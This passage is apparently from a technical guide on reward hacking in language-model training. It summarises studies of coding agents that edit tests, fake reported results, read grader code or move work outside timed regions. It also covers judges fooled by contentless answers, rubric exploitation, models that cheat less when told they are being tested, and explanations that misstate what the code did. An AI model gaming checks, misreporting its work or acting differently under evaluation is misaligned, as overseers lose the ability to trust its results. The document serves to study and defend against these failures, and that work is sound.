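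They then trained a version of the open model Tülu 3 8B, using the checks as the reward. The training constraints included IFEval's 25 and 29 new ones, none of which appears in IFBench. The model's score rose from 81% to 92% on IFEval and from about 25% to about 45% on IFBench. The training therefore helped with constraints the model had never practiced, but the model still failed more than half of the IFBench prompts.

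The gap between the two benchmarks measures more than overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues chose the new constraints partly for their difficulty. Two of their other experiments give cleaner evidence of overfitting. In one, adding more IFEval templates to the training data raised scores on IFEval but hardly changed them on IFBench. In the other, they kept the constraints the same and changed only the numbers, so a model might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and be tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained this way consistently did worse than models trained on the range used in the test. Training on a wider range that included the test's worked at least about as well as training on the test's range alone, and often better. A builder can widen a range without writing new checking code.

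The checks also ignored whether a response answered the request. Like the sorting test, they measured only properties of the output. One prompt asked for the most profitable price cut at a flower shop and added demands about length, keywords and highlighting. The trained model repeated the required keywords over and over instead of solving the problem. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general answer quality, the model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

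To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model, which estimates how much people would like a response. A response that satisfied a constraint earned an extra point if the reward model's score was above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score ended at 30%, so most of the gain on new constraints disappeared. The comparison is rough because this run lasted 1,100 steps, fewer than the typical 2,000.

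*VerIF* (2025) also combined code checks with a language model. On IFEval, which tests familiar constraints, a model trained with both reached 84.5%, compared with 76.2% without the code checks and 74.7% without the language model. On CFBench, whose checklists cover a wider range of constraints, removing the language model lowered the score from 72% to 59%, while removing the code checks made almost no difference. Code therefore suits counts and formats, but a grader that has to cover content needs more than code.

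Newer benchmarks cover more of what users ask for. IFBench's constraints concern format, style and structure and apply to the whole response. *LIFT* (2026) adds constraints on content and constraints that apply to only part of the response. It also includes a pipeline for producing more constraints, which is useful because a fixed list no longer tests whether models can follow new constraints once developers train on it.

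### How often coding agents exploit their tests

A coding agent can edit files and run programs, so it can often reach the grader as well as the task. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models realistic jobs with several steps, such as searching logs or speeding up a program. Every job had an honest solution, and the instructions did not mention cheating. A grader outside the agent's reach recomputed the results, while separate rules searched the agent's activity log for six kinds of exploit:

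- using answers left in files near the task
- altering the grader or its settings
- skipping required steps and faking their results
- satisfying a superficial check or a stand-in measure
- tailoring the solution to the visible tests
- disrupting the evaluation to avoid a bad score

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most common exploits, 31% of the total, were faked or skipped steps. In one task, the agent had to train a model and report how well it worked. The visible checker tested only whether the report contained three numbers and whether a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, made up plausible numbers and saved an empty file. The fake report and empty file passed the visible checks for the same reason the empty list passed GenProg's test.

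Models exploited loopholes more often when honest solutions took longer. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks that kept the same loopholes, which raised the typical number of tool calls in an honest solution from 12 to 23. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, for example from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smallest increases could be due to chance, but a rise in all 13 is unlikely to be. A low exploit rate on easy tasks therefore does not guarantee a low rate on hard ones.

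Thaman randomized intermediate outputs, verified each step, rejected malformed submissions, protected the grading files and limited which files the agent could read. Together, these simple defenses cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Stricter boundaries around the grader had the largest effect of any single defense, followed by limits on file access. The detection rules recognize only known kinds of exploit, so the exploit rates are lower bounds, and some of the drop could come from agents switching to exploits that the rules miss.

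In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task, for example by demanding the wrong result for one input. The agents were told to follow the written task, so any pass counted as cheating. On SWE-bench tasks, which involve real software with many files, GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions with one altered result. On the shorter, self-contained problems of LiveCodeBench, it passed 2.9%. Agents edited the tests, changed how the program compared values, returned different results on repeated calls, or recognized particular test inputs. Because cheating was the only way to pass, these rates are not comparable with Thaman's.

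The altered tests also help compare defenses. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and stopped agents from editing them, but left the other three methods open. Letting agents report a faulty task and stop reduced cheating on a set of contradictory SWE-bench tests from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but reduced it much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Some of the cheating therefore seems to happen because agents have no other way to finish.

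Instructions against cheating are less dependable. On contradictory LiveCodeBench tests, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but on SWE-bench it cut the rate only from 66% to 54%. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces results from a 2025 test by METR, an independent evaluator. The exploit rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, and 95% with a request to use methods the task's designer had likely intended.

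How often 2026 models are reported to exploit tests depends heavily on the task. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit the grader in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one coding test. In June, the software company Cursor used a model to review 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts on SWE-bench Pro. The model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Study results conflict on whether more capable models exploit tests more often.

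Exploits can also make a capability score nearly meaningless. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules. This gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate could exceed 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR considers none of these values reliable.

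Another difficulty is that a model may cheat less when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post with the most recent rates, from November 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment built to tempt it. Adding one line that told the model the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior lowered the rate to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. Across a whole benchmark of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. peralice calls the results very tentative, after only a couple of days of work.

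Anthropic's audits also suggest that awareness of being tested affects behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model with different safeguards. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped one of its choices. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. The card has little information about how the behavior changed, so builders can't simply correct a measured exploit rate for this effect. They should therefore also look for exploits in ordinary training runs, where nothing marks the task as a test.

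An agent's own account of its work is weak evidence too. peralice at first thought the grader had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2's solutions, because the model's explanations sounded honest. But the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described.

Timing has been a recurring weakness in graders. On a task that rewarded faster code, Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of work outside the function that the grader timed. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, moved all the relevant computation out of the timed part of a similar test, according to the web page *Reward Hacking*. In a forecasting test, Mythos Preview also found the grader's test data and trained on them.

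### A checklist for rule-based graders

Most of these items cost little compared with a training run.

| What to do | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Check the output against the input. | GenProg's empty list |
| Submit empty and deliberately wrong answers before training, by hand or with a program that generates them. | Answers that pass without any work, such as an empty model file |
| Generate new inputs for every run. | Programs that store the answers to known tests |
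| Use wide ranges for the numbers in constraints, and keep some types of constraint out of training. | Skills limited to the practiced constraints, as Pyatkin and colleagues found |
| Keep tests, targets and answer files out of the agent's reach. | Edited tests, deleted targets and copied answers |
| Give no credit when a file is missing or malformed. | The perfect scores after a program deleted GenProg's target files |
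| Recompute the results that the agent reports. | Made-up measurements, as in Thaman's tests |
| Time the whole run by the clock. | Sleeping programs and work moved outside the timed function |
| Read a sample of the rejected answers. | Right answers in unexpected notation, as in the examples from Aggarwal and colleagues |
| Let the agent report a faulty task and stop. | Tests that contradict the task, though some models rarely use the option |

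## Using a language model as judge

An LLM judge can grade work that fixed rules cannot cover, such as medical advice, but nobody can read the judge's rules. A person reading GenProg's sorting test could have seen that an empty list would pass, whereas a judge's weaknesses show up only when someone tests it or a learner finds them.

### How a judge's bias enters the reward

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

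judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's bias is the extra score it gives for features that do not make an answer better, such as length or flattery. Noise is random variation between verdicts. Under GRPO, adding the same bonus to every answer in a group does not affect training, and noise largely averages out over many groups. But a judge biased toward self-praise favors self-praising answers in every group, so training keeps pushing the learner to praise its own answers. Wang and colleagues call it reward hacking when the average bias rises during training while true quality stays flat or falls.

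In ordinary training, nobody can observe the three parts separately. The researchers therefore built CHERRL, a testbed in which they add a known bias themselves. One judge scores each answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge checks only whether the answer shows a chosen habit, which earns a bonus:

reward = first judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the habit is present, 0 if not)

An answer that scores 0.4 and shows the habit earns 0.9, more than an answer that scores 0.8 without it. The first judge, whose score serves as the reference score, is also a language model and may have its own biases. When two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by hand, their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

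### What happened when researchers planted biases

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on general instructions and on medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. They planted four habits, one per run: using particular words, ending with a warm phrase, praising its own answer, and using a fixed layout. In six of the eight runs, the model learned the habit and its reward kept climbing while the first judge's score stalled or fell. The two exceptions were warm endings on general instructions and the fixed layout on medical questions. The researchers suspect these habits were so rare in those settings that the model would have needed much longer to find them.

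Hacking began at widely varying times. To explain this, the researchers used the first 60 training steps to calculate an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful answer showed the habit divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. If 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful ones show a habit, the ratio is (0.2 ÷ 0.8) ÷ (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the habit is more common in unsuccessful answers.

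| Task | Planted habit | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Warm ending | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| General instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| General instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| General instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, hacking began later when the ratio was lower. This is likely because training reinforces everything in a successful answer, so a habit that often appears in good answers becomes more common. Six runs are few, but they suggest that a builder should worry most about a judge's biases toward features that good answers already tend to have.

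Reducing the bonus for particular words in medical answers from 1.0 to 0.3 only delayed the start of hacking from step 70 to step 133. The size of the bonus also hardly affected how fast the fixed layout spread once the model had found it. The layout spread more slowly than the other habits, probably because it was harder to produce. When asked directly for each habit, Qwen3-4B produced the layout in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

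The habits came with a loss of real ability. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias, but only 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias. On Arena-Hard, however, the model that had learned self-praise on general instructions scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without the bias. Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare answers, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this evaluator favors some of the same habits. A second judge may therefore miss a bias that it shares with the first.

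An agent can detect such habits from training logs without access to the reference score. One agent read only the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, and had to find the step at which hacking began. It detected hacking in all six runs at a cost of about five cents per run, and its estimates differed from the reference step by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined 16 points in training one at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A warm ending looks harmless in any single answer and becomes suspicious only when it is far more common in late answers than in early ones. The comparison also has to include the middle of training. In a development run, one version of the agent looked mainly at the first and last steps and dated the start of hacking to step 631 instead of 116.

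### Judges that accept answers without content

Judges also have weaknesses that nobody planted. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one when a training run collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference solution and replied yes or no. The learner ended up writing only a short opening phrase and no solution, and the judge kept accepting it. According to Gupta and Joshi, the same phrase made up 94% of the learner's outputs.

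Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten answers containing only punctuation or stock openings to several judges on five sets of questions. Llama 3 70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%. The rates were lower for GPT-4o (14.6%), Claude 4 Sonnet (12.4%) and o1 (6.0%), but still high enough for a learner to exploit. The figures show a kind of weakness to test for, but they don't give the rates for current judges, because these models date from 2024 and 2025.

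An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Zhao and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with human graders on normal answers, using a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.88, close to GPT-4o's 0.90. Normal test sets contain few contentless answers, so accepting them barely lowers a judge's score.

Neither using a larger judge nor combining step-by-step reasoning with majority voting reliably reduced false positives. In the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters showed good agreement and produced fewer false positives than the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's false-positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

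Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked much better in mathematics. The judge then received only the answer and the reference solution, and the rate for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on one set of problems and from 87.6% to zero on another. On a set of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Judging open-ended work also usually requires the question.

The prompt may also explain why studies appear to conflict. When Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of contentless or manipulative answers on the same Qwen2.5-72B, it accepted only about 1% of them. Their prompt for general-purpose judges left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. A false-positive rate therefore depends on both the judge and its prompt, so a builder should test the exact prompt that training will use.

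Retraining the judge helped most. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the contentless answers, none of which had appeared in its training data, and matched GPT-4o in its agreement with human graders. The researchers left fragments from other parts of an answer, such as the ending, to future work.

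Whether training collapses also depends on luck. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of ten training runs on mathematics problems with a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. Five runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs and within about 170 steps. One healthy run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train with.

### A more accurate judge can train a worse model

Huang and colleagues showed that making a judge more accurate can make training worse. In their training runs, a small judge rechecked every answer that the rules had rejected. This gives no protection against junk, because the judge can accept junk that the rules correctly rejected.

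The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge on about 20,000 examples of correct grading. On a fixed test of answers the rules had not accepted, the share of the judge's accepted answers that were correct rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with either the original or the fine-tuned judge as the rechecker and used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference score.

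With the fine-tuned judge, training went well for about 450 steps. Then the reward rose sharply while the reference score fell steeply. The learner had begun to submit single symbols and long stretches of gibberish. The best version of the model from that run averaged 55.6 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3 with the original judge and 55.0 with rules alone. On a second set of mathematics problems, it scored 55.5, compared with 58.7 with rules alone. On general science questions, it scored 35.9, slightly below its score of 36.4 before training, while training with rules alone raised the score to 41.4.

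The original judge was also vulnerable, accepting some kinds of junk more than 20% of the time, but the learner never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that their learner was too weak to do so. If so, a stronger learner could exploit the same judge. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploitation depends on exposure, a measure that includes how often the learner produces the pattern.

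A *discriminative* judge, which outputs its verdict directly, was harder to fool than *generative* judges, which write out their reasoning first. In tests with junk answers, the discriminative judge xVerify-3B-Ia accepted at most about 1% of each main kind. The researchers also used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, and the reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference score throughout. The trained model scored 21.7 on AIME 2024, a competition-level mathematics test, and matched or beat the models trained with the other judges. This was a single run in mathematics, where the judge has a reference answer to compare with.

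Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. A learner's answer can steer the reasoning that a generative judge writes, and training on right-or-wrong labels may teach a discriminative judge to ignore style. The second may matter more, because the judges in Zhao and colleagues' main test wrote no step-by-step reasoning and still accepted answers with no content. So telling a general-purpose model to answer only yes or no does not replace a judge trained to classify answers.

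### Measuring how a learner exploits a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at the company Scale AI turned a judge's verdicts on a rubric into a reward like this:

reward = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of undesired criteria avoided) ÷ sum of all weights

Negative weights mark undesired criteria, and the formula ignores the minus sign. For example, a rubric might give 5 points for the right diagnosis, 3 for saying when to seek urgent care, and −2 for inventing a source. An answer with the right diagnosis, nothing on urgent care and no invented source earns (5 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7. If the judge wrongly credits the answer with advice on urgent care, the score rises to 1.0.

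The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. They ran each training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no effect on training, graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Any difference between the panel's scores and the training judge's therefore comes from the judges.

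The panel's verdicts only approximate the truth. The researchers compared its members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. The strong training judge scored about the same, 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while the weak one scored 76.3 and 74.5.

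A rising reward can reflect better answers, judging errors or both. To separate them, the researchers looked at *newly credited* criteria, which the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. They then calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

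If the judge newly credits criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the whole panel rejects only the one worth 3, the rate is 3 ÷ 10 = 30%. The researchers regard the measured rate as a lower bound because it includes a credit only if every panel member rejects it.

| Measure | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
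| Share of all criteria wrongly credited before training, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Share of all criteria wrongly credited before training, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rises from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rises from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise in the exploitation rate is better evidence of hacking than its level. Verdicts on borderline answers change between checkpoints even if the model has not improved, and some of the newly credited answers are the judge's mistakes. The measured rate would therefore be above zero even without hacking, but this would not explain its rise of 26 percentage points in medicine under the weak judge. Learners with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise, so the problem was not limited to small models.

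Training with the weak judge improved the model at first. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. GPT-4.1, which was not one of the training judges or part of the panel, graded these answers.

### How judges misread criteria

The researchers examined all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described why the judge had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups:

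- **Partial credit for compound criteria (36.0%).** The criterion has several parts and the answer covers only some. For example, it asks for a recommendation and a warning, and the answer has only the recommendation.
- **Treating the implicit as explicit (34.6%).** The judge fills in something the answer never states, such as the reason for a recommendation.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer is on the right topic or names a related concept, but does not make the specific claim that the criterion requires.

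The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. A builder can therefore look for the same errors in any judge. In the largest subgroup, with 32.9% of all cases, the criterion joined two requirements and the answer met only one. Splitting such a criterion into two would give the judge simpler questions, although the study did not test this. The grading prompt already included the rule that a compound criterion earns credit only if the answer meets every part, so an instruction alone is not enough.

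### A signal for when to stop

Running a panel of three large models at every checkpoint is expensive. The same study therefore introduces the *self-internalization gap*, which needs only the learner. The learner first writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then measure how probable the learner finds those same answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

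If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the learner starts to write such answers without the rubric, the gap moves toward zero. The comparison works because the model is already good at following a rubric it is given. Before training, the panel gave its answers to the medical prompts 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it.

The gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97 in all four runs. Under the weak judge, both stopped improving in mid-training, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. The best stopping point according to the gap was always within 100 steps of the best one according to the panel's score.

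However, stopping training at the right time recovered little of the performance lost by using the weak judge. Even at its peak, the model trained with the weak judge scored 0.293 on HealthBench, compared with 0.319 for the model trained with the strong judge. The gap also depends on answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it cannot be expected to reveal when the rubric itself rewards the wrong things.

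### When the rubric is the problem

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. The Scale AI researchers asked the panel to compare medical answers from the original model with those from the model trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

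Without the rubrics, the panel rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lower for conciseness (−2.91), relevance (−1.10), factual correctness (−0.85) and overall quality (−1.02). The answers had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more incorrect claims.

The rubrics made this likely. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular style. Less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. The learner could therefore gain points by adding material and lose few if some of it was wrong.

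Two comparisons support this explanation without proving it. On HealthBench, where avoiding errors and unwanted content carries 22.5% of the weight, the trained model's overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. In medicine, overall quality as rated by GPT-5.4 fell by 0.95 points under the strong judge and 2.26 under the weak one, so a better judge limits the harm from an incomplete rubric but does not remove it.

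The verdict against the trained model may partly reflect the judges' instructions. The prompt for judging without rubrics asked for conciseness and told the judges to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. Judges with different instructions might have penalized length less, and no human experts compared the answers as wholes. Still, all three judges agreed on the direction of the change, and a builder can run the same comparison with only a few hundred prompts. If it shows a decline, a natural first remedy is to add criteria that penalize errors and padding. Rubric Dropout is meant to address the same problem by varying the rubric during training.

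### Choosing a judge and paying for it

Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone when the rules are precise and accept nearly all correct answers, and adding a judge after the rules when they reject too many correct answers. They prefer a discriminative model as the judge. This advice covers tasks with a reference answer. Open-ended tasks need a judge that can interpret a rubric, and the choice of model matters more for those tasks.

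Size and price are poor guides to choosing a judge. Before training, the Scale AI researchers compared several candidate judges with the panel on 1,000 prompts from each field. The small gpt-oss-20b agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical criteria, close to the 92.1% of gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9% and wrongly credited 37.1% of all criteria. A builder can repeat this test with the learner's own answers, and should look at wrongly credited criteria separately because those errors reward the learner. The researchers did not train with gpt-oss-20b, so they don't know whether it would have resisted exploitation as well as the larger model.

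Judges that reason before giving a verdict need more computation per answer. According to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, they also trained better models on open-ended tasks than judges that did not reason. The improvement depended on training the judge on a stronger judge's reasoning and letting it reason at length, so it is consistent with the poor results Zhao and colleagues got from only prompting for reasoning. But given enough training, the comparatively weak Llama-3.1-8B learned to write answers that fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so even a judge much stronger than the learner needs checking during training.

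The cost of using a judge for training adds up because it grades every attempt. The medical runs used 12,519 prompts with 16 attempts each over five passes through the data, which comes to about a million grading calls. That is $1,000 at a tenth of a cent per call, or $20,000 at two cents. Using a three-model panel for the training reward would triple the number of calls. Checking is much cheaper, because a three-model panel that grades 300 answers at each of 19 checkpoints makes 17,100 calls, less than 2% of the million that a single judge makes in training. A builder who cannot afford a strong judge for training can therefore usually afford one for checking.

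Another option is to train with a weaker grader and have a stronger one audit some of the answers it accepts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested this on programming and arithmetic tasks, starting with models that already cheated in about a quarter of their attempts. They audited the groups with the fewest accepted answers first, because GRPO gives an accepted answer the largest advantage when few others in its group pass. On the programming tasks, auditing about a third of accepted answers with this order brought cheating close to zero within about ten steps. Auditing groups in random order, with the same budget rule and penalty, resulted in a cheating rate of 36% to 52%.

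The size of the penalty also mattered. A passing program earned 3.5 points and a well-formed failing one 0.5. If every accepted answer in a group is a cheat and the audit lowers each to 0.5, all the rewards are equal and the learner learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues instead lowered them to 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5, which reverses every advantage, so training pushes away from cheating as strongly as it would have pushed toward it without the audit. When they lowered the rewards only to 0.5, auditing the groups with the fewest passes worked no better than auditing random groups.

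On the arithmetic tasks, this method needed 28% as many strong checks as auditing every accepted answer, and models trained the two ways scored within about two points of each other on new problems. The savings may be smaller with LLM judges. Li and colleagues assume that the stronger check is reliable, which is reasonable for a full test suite. But a strong LLM judge would sometimes reject a good answer, and a penalty this large would then teach the learner to avoid that answer.

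## Training against simulated users

Some tasks, such as booking a table or returning a purchase, take a whole conversation, so the learner needs someone to talk to while it works. A *simulated user* is a program that plays this part. It starts with a goal, states what it wants, answers questions and ends the conversation. A grader then scores the result. Even if the grader is perfect, the learner may come to rely on the way one particular program talks.

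### How a rule-based user works

The classic rule-based design keeps an *agenda*, a stack of things the user still has to say. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, give an example of a goal: find a moderately priced Italian restaurant in the east, book a table for five at 12:15 on Monday, and get the reference number. A conversation could then go like this:

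1. The program takes the top item off the stack and states the kind of restaurant it wants.
2. The learner proposes a restaurant. Hand-set rules and probabilities determine whether the program goes on to the booking or asks for another option.
3. If the learner replies that no restaurant fits, the program changes its goal, say from Italian to Spanish food, and puts the new request on top of the stack.
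4. Once the learner has booked a table and given the reference number, only the goodbye is left.

A rule-based simulated user needs no recorded conversations, but its designer has to write rules for many special cases. Shi and colleagues warned that a system that scores well with a simple simulator may not do well with people. A system trained with a better simulator may score lower but do better with people, because its training covered more complex situations.

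### Two simulators and real customers

The usual way to look for this problem is *cross-evaluation*, training with one simulator and testing with another. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues, 2018) compared an agenda-based user with a learned one. The learned user was a small neural network trained on 1,609 recorded conversations between people and a restaurant system. It wrote whole sentences and varied its replies, while the agenda-based user produced only codes for the meaning of each reply.

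The researchers trained five learners with each simulator for 4,000 conversations. A learner earned 20 points for a successful conversation and lost one point for each turn. The researchers then tested every learner with both simulators and recruited people online to hold 250 conversations with each of four learners.

| Trained with | Success with the rule-based user | Success with the learned user | Success with people |
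|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based user | 99.5% | 45.5% | 88.5% and 90.0% |
| Learned user | 94.0% | 96.6% | 91.8% and 93.4% |

The simulator columns show averages over five learners. The last column shows two learners per row, the one that did best with the rule-based user and the one that did best with the learned user.

Learners trained with the rule-based user succeeded with people about nine times in ten, but failed more than half the time with the other simulator. Testing only with simulators would therefore have made their training look much worse than it did with people. Pooling the two learners in each row gives success rates with people of 89.3% against 92.6%, a gap of about 3 points with a margin of error of about 3.6.

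Selection explains part of the contrast. The learner that reached 90.0% with people had scored 71.5% with the learned user, far above its row's average. Even so, the gap between it and the best learner in the other row shrank from 26.5 points with the learned user to 1.8 with people. The human test was also easier in one respect, because every goal was achievable and no customer had to change plans. The learned user probably had oddities too, so a learner could fail with it for reasons that never come up with people.

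A low score with an unfamiliar simulator therefore shows a mismatch between the learner and that simulator, but not how often people will run into it. It is more informative to compare how each simulator's learners do with the other simulator. Learners trained with the learned user scored only 5.5 points lower with the rule-based user than learners that had trained with it. The gap was 51.1 points when learners trained with the rule-based user were tested with the learned one. This suggested that the learned user was the better teacher, as did the human test.

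With longer training, learners trained with the learned user did worse with the rule-based user. Their success rate with the rule-based user fell from 97.3% after 1,000 conversations to 94.0% after 4,000, while their success rate with the learned user rose from 95.4% to 96.6%. The drop occurred in all five runs, and Kreyssig and colleagues suggest that the learners had begun to exploit flaws in the learned user. Learners trained with the rule-based user showed no such decline. A builder who checks only the training simulator would keep the later version, so it helps to choose the stopping point with a *held-out teacher*, one that the learner never trains with.

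### A nearly deterministic customer

Today a language model usually plays the user, working from a prompt that describes the customer and the goal. Its *temperature* setting controls how much its wording varies. If a word has probability *p* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. If two words have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the odds of the first over the second from 1.5 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the model picks the first word 98% of the time.

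In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how the randomness of a simulated customer affects a learner. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on customer-service tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer at a temperature of either 0.1 or 1.0. The grader compared the final database with the correct one, so the learner could not earn reward just by sounding convincing. Training reward rose faster and reached a higher level with the low-temperature customer.

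That alone would not prove overfitting, since a predictable customer may simply be easier to serve. Zeng and colleagues found stronger evidence when they tested the learners with GPT-4.1 as the customer. On retail tasks, the learner from the low-temperature runs peaked around step 600 to 700 of training and then declined sharply. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the same learner showed no decline. The learner trained at a temperature of 1.0 held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other one. The researchers conclude that the low-temperature learner had overfitted to its simulator's phrasing.

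The same study's main result does not include this check. The trained model scored 79.5% on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer, as it had in training. For several of the competing models, GPT-4.1 played the customer instead.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

A higher temperature makes a model's replies more varied, but they still come from a model trained to be helpful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much such replies differ from human behavior. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The same agent served every customer.

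People wrote more tersely and less politely than the simulators. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns but 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Polite language appeared in 15.3% of people's turns and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulators tended to give all the details at the start and complained less when something went wrong. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the people but with up to 77.8% of the customers played by general-purpose models.

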